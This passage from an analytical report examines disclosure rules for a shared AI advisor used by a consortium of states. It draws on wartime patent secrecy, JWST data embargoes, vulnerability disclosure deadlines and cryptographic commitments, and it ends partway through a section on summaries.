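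Officials could lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology or if the invention had lost its strategic value. However, any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, and one official admitted to a "natural tendency" to "play it safe". Case-by-case review had mostly failed to lift orders, but after the war ended, the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the remaining ones at once in November 1945. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

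Because the secrecy orders ended together, early applications were kept secret much longer than late ones. The orders delayed patents from 1940 by about two and a half years but did not clearly delay those from 1945. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, using later citations to measure how much other inventors built on them. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, patents kept secret longer were less likely to be cited. Relative to ordinary patents, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than secret patents from 1940.

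The gap was largest for inventions that followed three or four years later, after which it faded. Gross takes this to mean that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that the originals weren't permanently forgotten. He found no such effect for the government's research contractors, or for all firms taken together. This may be partly because contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

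The firms that received the orders also became less likely to patent in the affected fields. Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to how many of their wartime applications in a field had been made secret. His estimates imply that a firm whose applications were all made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none made secret. The difference was nearly as large in the late 1950s. The effect was greater for small firms and for firms without a government research contract.

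The policy kept the technology out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945. But Gross could not establish the effect on the whole economy, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and the citation records begin only in 1947.

A wartime order also stopped the inventor from selling the invention freely, which a confidential answer would not do. A member could still build and sell the battery from request A, so it would have less reason to abandon the field than the firms Gross studied. The loss of follow-on work is more relevant, because the other nine members cannot improve a chemistry they have never seen. With an advisor's help, they would presumably build on each other's results faster than laboratories did in the 1940s, so two and a half years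 of secrecy might set them back more.

### Members can take their questions elsewhere

However much the others would gain from openness, a member will put a question to the shared advisor only if

v − x ≥ u

where v is the value of the answer to the asker, x is the harm it expects from other people reading the exchange, and u is the value of its best alternative, which may be a private AI system or not asking at all. If the advisor's answer to request B is worth 30 to the asker and a private system's answer is worth 20, the asker will accept an expected harm of at most 10. That is probably very little for a document that describes how to shut down its grid.

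The consortium wants this condition to hold for requests A and B and to fail for request C. Openness must therefore be high enough to deter C but low enough to keep B. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, the minimum needed to deter C may be higher than the maximum that keeps B, in which case no single level of openness can do both. The consortium cannot solve this by choosing a stricter rule for C, because the asker will present C as something like B.

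Members are more likely to stay in the consortium and take their most sensitive questions elsewhere than to leave, since membership may also bring a vote, a share of the profits and some protection against the other members' schemes. American officials had a similar worry in August 1945, when they discussed whether to continue secrecy orders in peacetime. Gross reports that some feared the policy would drive invention underground, away from the patent system. Members with good AI systems of their own can most easily avoid the shared advisor, and they are probably also the ones whose questions the others most need to see.

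## Publication after a waiting period

An embargo publishes each answer after a wait. This is close to ideal for request A, the cheaper battery chemistry. For request C, the hidden hold over another member's graphite, the result depends on how long the wait lasts and who can extend it.

### Ways to end an embargo

The simplest embargo has a fixed term, so that every answer is published, say, two years after the advisor gives it. Everyone can work out the date, and nobody has to decide when to release each answer. But two years may be far too long for an answer about a negotiating position and far too short for one about a power grid.

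An embargo can instead end with an event, such as the repair of a fault or the launch of a product. This matches the need for secrecy more closely, but the asker often controls the event. A member that never wants to publish the weak points of its old grid can delay the last repair. Someone also has to check that the repair has been made.

A renewable embargo ends on a set date unless someone extends it. The wartime patent orders that Gross studied had the opposite default and stayed in force unless four agencies agreed to lift them. A consortium could publish each answer on the set date unless its staff find a specific reason to wait.

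Working rules often mix these types. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company publishes software flaws that its Claude AI models find. It aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a fix comes out, if sooner. It may add 14 days if the people repairing the software are making progress and ask for more time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. A consortium could usefully copy the rule of publishing on the fixed date or after the event, whichever comes first, because a party that controls the event then can't use it to postpone publication past that date.

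### How long the wait can be

The simple model of deterrence gives a rough limit. With the same invented values, including a permanent advantage worth V = 100 and an exposure cost of S = 40, disclosure deters the request when

0.9 × 0.98^T > 100/(100 + 40)

This requires 0.98^T to be above about 0.794, so T has to be below about 11.4 months. In whole months, the longest embargo that would deter the request is 11 months.

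That assumes exposure ends the whole advantage. Suppose the asker also banks a lasting gain, K, at the start, which exposure can't undo. It might sign long supply contracts on the strength of the answer, or simply learn how the target's factories work. The condition becomes

q·d^T > (V + K)/(V + S)

With K = 20, the right side rises from 0.71 to 0.86, and the longest embargo that deters falls to about 2.4 months. If K is above 26, even immediate publication does not deter. The case for an embargo is therefore much weaker when the asker can quickly turn an answer into something permanent.

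A harsher penalty allows a longer wait, but the required penalty rises fast. If there is no lasting gain, a two-year embargo would need an exposure cost of about 80, double the original value. A five-year embargo would need about 273, and it is hard to think of a penalty that large that the members would impose on a major power over a five-year-old question.

Renewals also weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how long the asker expects to wait. A six-month embargo is easily short enough to deter if it always ends on time, but it stops deterring if the asker expects a better than even chance of an extension each time the term runs out.

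The 11-month limit is probably too long, since an effective response becomes less likely as the scheme advances. If that chance is 0.8 rather than 0.9, the limit is under six months.

### A telescope with a one-year head start

The James Webb Space Telescope is a useful comparison because it is also a shared instrument whose users bring their own questions. Astronomers propose observations, a committee chooses among them, and each winning team gets its data first. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the telescope's science programme, calls this head start an exclusive access period.

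STScI's *JWST Data Rights and Duplications* sets a default waiting period of 12 months for smaller programmes and those in the "Survey" category, and no waiting period for large programmes, calibration work and "Treasury" programmes. A team in one of the groups with no default waiting period can request one, but must justify the request, which the selection committee reviews. Teams entitled to 12 months can choose six months, three months or none instead.

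The waiting period runs separately for each visit the telescope makes to a target, according to STScI's *Exclusive Access Period*. It starts when the calibrated data reach the archive, so some of a long programme's data can be public while the rest is still private. Lead investigators can give named colleagues early access or give up the remaining time. The institute's director can grant an extension only in limited cases. Throughout the period, anyone can see what the telescope has observed and sign up for an alert when the data come out.

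STScI gives the team a head start so that it has time to work out and publish its results. Without one, a group might spend months on a proposal and then lose the discovery to a faster group that only had to download the files. Small teams and people with heavy teaching loads would presumably lose most often. Some teams might rush out weaker papers, and others might stop proposing their best ideas.

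The argument for having no waiting period is that a year's wait delays everyone else, and many people can use the same image for different purposes. STScI asks applicants to seriously consider a shorter period, citing the possible benefit to the community, particularly from Survey programmes. The benefit is probably larger when a programme uses a lot of telescope time and produces data that many groups want. A large programme also needs less protection, because it is likely to have enough people to analyse its own data quickly.

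A consortium could adopt the same principle for request A. A member that used a small share of the advisor's computing time could wait a year before publishing the answer, while one that occupied the advisor for a month would have to publish immediately. But a thorough search for weak points in a national grid might be a very large request, and publishing the results immediately would be disastrous. The size of a request is some indication of how much the other members could gain from the answer, but very little indication of how much harm the answer could do.

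Webb also protects the head start with a rule against duplicates. A new observation generally counts as a potential duplicate if it has the same target and instrument settings as an earlier one, and an exposure time within a factor of four. The second team then has to give a scientific justification. Without such a rule, a rival could get around the embargo by requesting the same observation.

A shared advisor has this problem because the embargo on request A does not stop another member from asking for a cheaper battery chemistry the next morning, and the advisor may well give the same answer. Refusing the second member would give the first a monopoly on the answer to an obvious question, and would reveal that somebody had already asked. Answering both would probably be better. The first member's head start would then cover only the parts of the answer that depended on its own laboratory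 results, which the second member could not include in its question.

The Webb telescope is decent evidence that a shared institution can run a one-year embargo, with few exceptions, for secrets like the one in request A, where the worst result of a delay is that other people start work later. It provides little evidence about deterrence, because an astronomer can't use a year of exclusive access to her observations to cut off another team's graphite, and the rules were never meant to prevent that kind of harm.

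### Why software flaws have deadlines

Embargoes on software flaws involve more dangerous information. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to break into a computer or steal data. The person who finds one usually reports it privately to the vendor (the company that makes the software) or to the maintainers, who look after free software and are often volunteers. The vendor or maintainers write a fix, called a patch, which users then have to install. Publishing before the patch exists can help attackers, but a vendor that never expects publication has little reason to hurry.

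Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other organisations, reports that its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a patch was ready.

By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of the team's 2,131 reports under the deadline. From February 2015 the team could grant an extra 14 days to a vendor that was about to finish. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 reports since then within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight, so about 80 per cent of the flaws still open on day 90 had a fix two weeks later. This is partly because the team gave the extra time only to vendors that had promised a fix within it, but vendors also seem to have been working to the deadline.

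These are Project Zero's own figures, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Software companies also got better at sending out updates over the same years, for many reasons. Still, the deadline probably explains a good share of the faster responses. The change from "over six months, or never" to about three months is large, and one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years of reports on the same product.

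The team also rarely made exceptions, so vendors could believe that it would keep to its deadline. It had extended the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases. One of the longest extensions, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

The comparison fits request C poorly, though. A vendor facing a deadline can avoid embarrassment by fixing the flaw, which is what everyone wants. A member plotting to control another's graphite could avoid most of the consequences by finishing before publication, so a known date might make it buy the refineries faster. A deadline encourages people to speed up whatever they need to do before publication, which works well for a member repairing its grid after request B, provided the repair can be done in time.

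### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, two of the best-known finders of vulnerabilities, decided that their embargoes were too long. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced Project Zero's new schedule on 13 November, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

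| Finder and type of information | Old wait | New wait |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, flaws in general | 90 days without a fix, or 30 days after a fix made in time | 90 days from the report; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
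| Anthropic, full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Both organisations' main reason is that AI has made it much more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Anthropic argues that a 90-day wait made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. Silvanovich adds that language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once.

Under Project Zero's old *90+30 policy*, if a vendor issued a patch on day 47, the team waited until day 77 to publish the details of the vulnerability, so that users had time to install the patch. Silvanovich now thinks this extra month gives users "a false sense of secrecy", because attackers can get the details from the patch.

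Under the new rule, publication will also no longer depend on repairs, though Project Zero will still track them. The team used to contact vendors several times about a single report to agree on whether they had fixed the flaw. These discussions were becoming unmanageable because the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. A consortium whose advisor answered thousands of questions would have the same difficulty with any embargo that lasted "until the problem is solved".

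Infosecurity Magazine points out that Anthropic gives serious flaws a shorter wait, whereas Project Zero treats all flaws alike because attackers are no less likely to find a minor one. Project Zero has a point, since a worse flaw does more damage both if the team publishes it before the fix and if attackers find it during the wait, and these two effects roughly cancel out. But Anthropic's approach seems better when reports arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, because a shorter deadline for serious flaws helps them decide what to fix first.

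OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, and thought vendors might need longer to fix them. It therefore left its timelines "open-ended by default". Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025) sets no strict publication dates but lists events that can justify publication, such as the vendor's permission, evidence of an attack, or the vendor's failure to act with proper diligence.

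OpenAI does not appear to have replaced this with a fixed deadline. In October 2026 it was still asking maintainers and researchers how long such embargoes should run, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Under its proposed plan for critical flaws, OpenAI would revisit the date if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

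Project Zero's earlier experience is evidence against open-ended timelines, because vendors were slow when they could choose the date. OpenAI keeps the right to publish if a vendor is slow, which is better than leaving the choice to the vendor, but the vendor has to guess when OpenAI will publish. That uncertainty would be worse for a shared advisor, because a plotter could hope for a long wait while an honest member worried that disclosure would come too soon.

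### What the people who fix the flaws say

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut would give attackers details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. They also worried that staff would fix flaws with deadlines before more dangerous flaws without deadlines, and that some vendors would give up if they saw no chance of meeting the date. Because of these concerns, Silvanovich spread the cut over more than a year.

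Volunteer maintainers have less spare capacity than companies. Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, on the "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports these projects were already receiving in April. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Commenting on VulnCheck's figures in the ITPro article, Josh Bressers thinks teams can no longer solve the problem by patching faster.

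Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix all but one of the flaws her team reported to them in 2026, and that the other took 31. This is encouraging, but Project Zero is a small team that sends unusually good reports. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for only 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, and some of those it sent without an outside check may be false alarms, so the figure doesn't show how many will miss a 30-day deadline. It does suggest that a project can cope with a few excellent reports and still struggle with a large number of reports.

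Anthropic has itself been slow to enforce its deadline. When serious reports had passed the old 90-day limit, it gave their maintainers another 30 days before publication. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The extension may have been sensible, but extending an embargo whenever the deadline looks painful weakens deterrence, even when each extension has a good reason.

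AI has also weakened Project Zero's older defence of publishing unfixed flaws. The team used to argue that publication gave attackers little help, partly because turning a report into a working attack took skill and a lot of further work. If language models now do much of that work, an unfixed flaw is more dangerous both during the wait and on the day it is published. The case for a short deadline therefore depends on how much faster vendors become at fixing flaws. If they barely speed up, a short deadline will expose more people.

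Request B is an extreme version of this problem. Anthropic makes an exception for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and agrees a separate timeline with the vendor. A grid operator that has to order new transformers can't meet a 30-day deadline, however much pressure it is under.

### When outsiders can find the same answer

An embargo protects a secret only from people who can't discover it for themselves. The evidence that AI has made rediscovery common is patchy but fairly consistent. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand told a vendor about a flaw in April 2026 and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, software distributors had agreed to a five-day embargo to prepare patches together, but other people found and published the same type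 of flaw within hours, before any distributor was ready.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to repair flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, during which the security company Wiz independently found and reported the same flaws. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase comes from people sending more reports of every kind, so the chance that any one flaw has a second finder may have risen much less. Anthropic also sees more rediscovery but gives no rate.

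A small calculation shows why this favours shorter embargoes. Let h be the chance each month that an outsider discovers the secret. An embargo of T months then provides, on average,

(1 − (1 − h)^T)/h

months in which the secret is still secret. If h is 2 per cent, a 12-month embargo provides nearly 11 months of real secrecy. If h is 30 per cent, it provides only about 3.3, and the first three months account for 2.2 of them. The last nine months add about one month of protection.

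The sender of request C still benefits from the full 12-month embargo. An outsider may well work out how somebody could corner the graphite market, but members wouldn't learn from this that one of them is doing it. Rediscovery therefore reduces what honest members gain from a long embargo but barely reduces what the plotter gains.

How much this matters depends on what went into the answer. Anyone can download open-source software and analyse it with an AI model, so outsiders start with the same material as the finder. An answer about one country's grid may depend on network diagrams that only the operator has, in which case an equally capable AI without them could not reproduce it. An answer about a fault in a common make of transformer is much closer to the software case, and other owners need the warning sooner.

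The consortium could test this easily by having its staff put the question to the advisor again without the asker's private information and compare the two answers. If the answers were nearly the same, a long embargo would give little protection against anyone with a comparable system, but if they were very different, the asker would have a better claim to more time. The test would overstate the danger from outsiders with weaker AI and would not reveal the asker's motives, but its result would be harder to fake than a statement that the answer is sensitive.

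### When slower reports can help

A longer wait has weakened deterrence in everything so far, but there is an exception in game theory. In 1991 the economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce published a model of partners who cooperate over a long period and see only unreliable signs of whether anyone has cheated. In the model, if the partners are patient enough, reporting those signs after a longer lag can support more cooperation. When the signs are reliable, a longer lag only makes cooperation harder.

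The reason involves false alarms. Suppose reviewers check each month's log for minor misuse of the advisor by a member. They raise an alarm in 10 per cent of months when everyone is honest and in 50 per cent of months when a member has cheated. Cheating for a month earns the member 1 unit. Because cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points, a penalty of 2.5 units is just enough to deter it. An honest member then loses an average of 0.25 units a month to false alarms.

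Now suppose the reviewers report every two months, and the consortium imposes a penalty only if there was an alarm in both months. An honest member has a 1 per cent chance of being penalised, and a member that cheats in one of the two months has a 5 per cent chance. The penalty has to rise to 25 to deter cheating, but honest members now lose an average of 0.25 every two months, half as much as before. A member that cheats in both months gains 2 but adds 6 to its expected penalty, so this isn't worthwhile either.

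The delay is essential because it keeps the threat of a penalty in place during the second month. If members learned after the first month that it had raised no alarm, they would know that no penalty could follow and could cheat freely in the second.

The consortium cannot lengthen the delay indefinitely, because each extra month in the example multiplies the necessary penalty by ten. If the members can impose a penalty of at most 40, as in the simple model, they can use a two-month report but not a three-month one, which needs a penalty of 250. Impatient members would care less about later penalties, so the longest workable delay would be even shorter.

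The argument applies to the ambiguous questions a shared advisor would receive every day, such as which companies refine graphite or which of them are short of cash. Each is weak evidence of a plot, and a consortium that reacted to every one would punish a lot of honest market research. Releasing the log every two months would let members judge the pattern of questions. The benefit would be largest where suspicion damages cooperation among all members, and smaller where the consortium can use the log to penalise one member without hurting the rest.

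A waiting period doesn't suit a request that is plainly harmful and could benefit the asker before the next report. The evidence in such a case is already good, so waiting does little to prevent a mistake and gives the asker time to buy the refineries.

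## Announcing at once that a sealed answer exists

An embargo deters a plotter only if the plotter expects the record to last until the embargo ends. With the invented values used so far, a six-month embargo stops deterring request C if the asker thinks there is more than about a one-in-ten chance of getting the record altered or lost before then. So the consortium needs a record that nobody can change unnoticed. Cryptographers have an easy way to make one, which also lets the consortium announce immediately that an answer exists without revealing its content.

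### How a commitment works

A commitment is a short published code that later proves nobody has altered a hidden text. It is usually made with a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length code called a hash. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash. If the function is sound, there is no practical way to work back from the hash to the text or to find two texts with the same hash.

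For the answer to request B, the steps would be as follows.

1. The consortium's staff add a long random number to the answer.
2. They hash the two together and publish the hash, but keep the answer and the number secret.
3. When the embargo ends, they publish the answer and the number.
4. Anyone can hash these again and compare the result with the hash published earlier. If they match, the answer is the one the staff sealed.

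The random number stops outsiders from guessing the answer. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig imagine a state with 300 missile silos that promises to keep 200 of them empty without saying which. It publishes one hash for each empty silo. If it hashed only the silo names, anyone could hash all 300 names and see which hashes were on the list. The state therefore hashes "Silo D-96" together with a random number such as 8096460246.

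A real scheme would need a longer number than this example's ten digits. They leave about three trillion combinations, which a good graphics card could probably try in less than an hour. The advisor's answers could be even easier to guess than silo names, since some would be just yes or no.

A hash function can also become unsafe over time. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, mention SHA-1, an older function for which researchers produced two different documents with the same hash. People had expected this for years, so there was time to switch to a newer function.

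Rivals may also suspect each other's hash functions of having hidden weaknesses. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry (2025), working with Daniil Zhukov, puts an American hash and a Russian hash side by side, so that a cheat would have to defeat both to alter a text. However, the text could be revealed if either function leaked it. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that protect against both alteration and leaks as long as one of the functions is sound.

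### What a commitment does not prove

A matching hash shows that the text is unchanged, but the text may still be false. The advisor may have been wrong, or the staff may have sealed a record of a conversation that never took place.

Members also can't tell from a list of hashes whether it is complete. The staff could number the entries and include each entry's hash in the next one, so that removing an entry would break the chain. But a member with a friend in the control room might still get an answer that was never logged. The best protection is probably a machine that releases each answer only after publishing its hash, though members would then need to trust the machine.

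A hash also can't force anyone to open the record, and nobody can recover a lost answer from it. The consortium could give every member an encrypted copy of each record and split the key among them. Any seven of the ten members could then open a record together, but no single member could read or destroy it.

### Anthropic's ledger of hidden flaws

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale since April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to find flaws in important software, the company published hashes for many unfixed flaws and promised to release the details after they were fixed. In May it opened a public ledger, where it adds information to each entry in stages.

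- Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the entry contains only a hash and a date.
- Once Anthropic has sent its report, the entry adds the flaw's status, its date of discovery and ratings of how serious it is.
- When the waiting period ends, Anthropic adds the name of the software and the type of flaw, and publishes the text behind the hash so that anyone can check it.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of that text, including a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but no random number. Omitting the random number is probably safe for a long technical report, since nobody is likely to guess several paragraphs word for word. It would be a serious mistake for the advisor's yes-or-no answers, which are easy to guess.

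Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws an entry. It also keeps the date and marks the entry as withdrawn, with a line through it if the details were still secret. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because it retracted the finding, because the flaw was already known, or because someone edited the text and so created a new hash. If the details were still secret, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

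That would be a dangerous loophole for a consortium, because the sender of request C could ask the staff to withdraw the entry as a mistake. So the staff should open a withdrawn entry on the same date as any other.

The ledger has grown quickly. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May and 5,087 by 2 November, when the ledger had 7,349 entries. The remaining entries are presumably flaws it had not yet reported, withdrawals and duplicates. By that date its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, about five times the number of entries. Anthropic lists only those it has reported or plans to report, so checking every hash would reveal nothing about the rest.

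Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has examined the ledger twice. In June, he reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had added nothing to it in almost three weeks and had not published the details of ten flaws past its 90-day deadline. The hashes made this delay visible but did not end it.

Later in the summer, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawals among 2,736 entries, or about 9 per cent. He also found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with 421 in Anthropic's headline figures. Part of that gap may be patched flaws whose details Anthropic was still withholding.

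Garrity's most important criticism for a consortium is that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the dates on entries did not show when outsiders could first see them. Anthropic notes that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. A commitment protects a text only once somebody else has a copy of the hash. If the consortium published its hashes every few months, the staff could rewrite any answer in the meantime, so the consortium should send each hash to every member within minutes.

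### Project Zero's early notices

Anthropic hides the name of the affected software until the end of the wait. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has instead named the vendor and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires.

Tim Willis of Project Zero gave the main reason for the notices when the trial began. A chip company may write a fix for its own code, but users are safe only after a phone maker adds the fix to its software and they install the update. A phone maker that sees a notice knows to ask the chip company about it. Willis described each notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and hoped the notices would also help people track how long a fix takes to reach users.

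Many notices together reveal much more than a single one does. On 3 November 2026, the list from Google Project Zero (2026) had 44 open reports. Apple had received 33 of these, and 30 of those were about software that handles images. Attackers probably knew already that image software is a good place to look for flaws, but from the list they can see that one of the best teams in the world keeps finding them there.

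It is hard to tell whether the notices have sped up repairs, because there is no comparison group. They haven't yet improved tracking much. For 46 of the 57 resolved reports on the 2026 list, the date a fix first reached a user's device is unknown.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when it reduces confidence in its competitors' products.

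The second worry looks weaker now. Of the six flaws on the November list that were past their deadline, five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Publishing every notice under a fixed rule seems to give decent protection against a biased publisher. A consortium should do the same, because staff who could choose which questions to announce could embarrass one member and protect another.

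The worry about panic is harder to dismiss. A member that reads "question about graphite supply" cannot tell whether a neighbour is planning a takeover or making a routine purchase. Adding a severity rating, as Anthropic does, would help if the rating were reliable. But the consortium would refuse requests it could recognise as harmful, so most of those it announced would have low ratings.

### Sealing a whole declaration in advance

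Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow for talks in which one side wants a full declaration before it makes concessions and the other fears handing over a list of targets. In their example, North Korea would commit to a complete list of its nuclear and missile sites at the start and then reveal the sites one at a time.

The scheme divides the country into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites, but it writes an entry for every point, including those where it has nothing to declare. Each entry includes a random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors, to show that North Korea did not prepare the entry before receiving their number. North Korea hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publishes only that hash.

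Changing any entry would change the final hash. To disclose one site, North Korea reveals that site's entry and the 18 other hashes that inspectors need to recompute the final hash. Inspectors can't learn anything about other sites from these hashes. North Korea can also disclose a site in two steps, giving its location and purpose first and the number of warheads just before an inspection.

The empty entries help test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects a hidden site, it names the location and North Korea opens that entry. If the entry declares a site, inspectors can visit it later, in its turn. If the entry is empty, they visit promptly. Leaving a site out is therefore risky, provided North Korea admits the inspectors.

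A consortium could use the same idea by giving each member a fixed number of slots per day and filling the unused ones with a sealed "no question". A member with good grounds for suspicion could then ask the staff to open a neighbour's slots for one day without exposing the rest of that neighbour's log. Outsiders also couldn't tell how many questions a member asked on a given day, so they wouldn't notice if a state sent a burst of questions after a blackout.

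The comparison doesn't extend to inspections, because an inspector can visit a field in North Korea to confirm that it is empty, but members can't directly check whether one of them asked a question. They would have to rely on the machine that fills the slots and on indirect evidence, such as whether the advisor used more computing power than the log accounts for.

Perry and Zhukov apply commitments to individual warheads. Whenever a country moves or repairs one, it sends the other side a commitment to the details, with the hash of the warhead's previous entry sealed inside. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing the entry itself. At agreed intervals, the other side picks some entries and asks to see particular details, such as a location.

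Perry and Zhukov built a prototype and tested it on made-up records. A proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and less than 0.025 seconds to check, which would be practical for warheads but slow for an advisor that answers questions all day. The prototype also depends on each country making honest entries in its own database. Perry and Zhukov argue that countries keep these databases accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous. A shared advisor has an advantage because a machine outside the asker's control would write the record.

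A consortium could use such proofs to show that simple rules are being followed, for example that every sealed entry has a publication date less than a year away. But no one knows how to write a rule that determines whether a question about graphite is harmless.

### What to announce about each request

The consortium could immediately announce that somebody has asked a question, who asked it, and its broad subject. Each of these disclosures would reveal different information.

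| Public at once | Request A, a cheaper battery | Request B, the asker's own grid | Request C, a rival's graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash and a date | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if empty slots hide the number of questions | Almost nothing |
| The asker's name | Little, since every member asks questions | Little, unless questions bunch together after a blackout | Little |
| The subject | Somebody is working on batteries | Somebody is worried about a grid | Somebody is interested in graphite |
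| The name and the subject | Which member is betting on batteries | Which member fears for its grid | Which member the target should watch |

Publishing a hash and a date does not warn anybody, so it adds nothing to deterrence during the embargo. It does make later disclosure more certain, because the asker can no longer hope that a friendly official will change the text. The consortium should do it for every answer, because it burdens honest members so little. It may even help them, since the asker of request A could later prove that it had the battery chemistry before a rival patented it.

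The asker's name adds little on its own, because all ten members would use the advisor constantly. The subject is much more useful, because a target that sees a notice about graphite can sign a second supplier without knowing who asked.

The simple model gives a rough idea of how much this is worth. Let r be the chance that the notice leads the target to protect itself in time, so that the asker gains nothing, and suppose that any penalty has to wait until the full record opens after T months. The notice and the later disclosure together deter the request when

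r·q·d^T·S > (1 − r)·(V − q·d^T·(V + S))

The left side is the asker's expected penalty if the notice works, and the right side is its expected profit if the notice fails, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. With the usual values, the asker expects to gain about 22 units under a two-year embargo alone, and to lose about 22 units if the notice works. The request therefore stops being worthwhile once r is slightly above one half. With a five-year embargo, r would have to be about 85 per cent.

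So an early notice could make a two-year embargo workable, whereas the limit without one was about 11 months. But this assumes that members would still punish a scheme that had failed two years earlier, and Iklé's work gives good reason to doubt that. If they would not punish it, the notice would still protect the target, but the asker would lose nothing by trying.

Publishing the asker's name along with the subject would bring pressure on the asker sooner, but it would also badly expose request B. If the name is left out, the target of request C may suspect the wrong neighbour and retaliate against it. On balance, it seems better to publish the subject at once and seal the name with the answer, at least where several members could plausibly have asked.

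The asker should not write the subject label, because a plotter would call its graphite questions "market research". The advisor could assign the labels, and auditors could check a sample. In Patton and Podvig's scheme, a public random number determines which silo the state must show to be empty, so the state can't steer the choice. The consortium could pick its sample the same way. If auditors opened one question in twenty, a member that had disguised ten questions would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one being opened. Auditors would also read one in twenty of each honest member's questions, which is a serious drawback for request B unless the auditors are very discreet.

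The labels also have to be specific enough to be useful. A label like "raw materials" would cover so many harmless questions that the graphite buyer would soon stop reading the notices. The buyer would read a notice labelled "graphite refining", but an equally narrow label on request A, such as "sodium batteries", would reveal to competitors which chemistry the asker had chosen.

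## Summaries and redacted answers

A summary can show whether the asker wants to buy graphite or to control who else can buy it, which a notice labelled "graphite refining" doesn't show. The consortium could publish the summary on the day of the answer. It is hard, though, to write summaries that reveal the purpose of request C without revealing the weak points in request B.

### Redactions, summaries and statistics

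Readers of a redacted answer know that the remaining words are the advisor's own, and they can check this if the staff publish a separate commitment for each paragraph. But the gaps can reveal what was removed. If a black bar eight letters long follows "the weakest substation is at", anyone with a map can narrow the name to a few candidates. Redaction also works much better when only a small part of the answer is secret, such as one formula in ten harmless pages about batteries. It would remove most of a list of a grid's weak points.

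A summary is a new text, so its layout need not follow the original, and the staff can write "several sites" where the answer names them. It is also easier to abuse, because nobody can check it against a commitment until the original is open, and because it can be accurate but misleading, as "A member asked about investment opportunities in minerals" would be for request C.

Aggregate statistics describe many answers together, for example "members asked 212 questions about energy in March". They usually reveal the least about any one member, but they do almost nothing to deter a single plot, because the target can't tell that one of the 212 questions was about its own supplies. They are probably most useful for showing how members use the advisor overall and how often the staff redact answers.

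### What a summary of request C has to include

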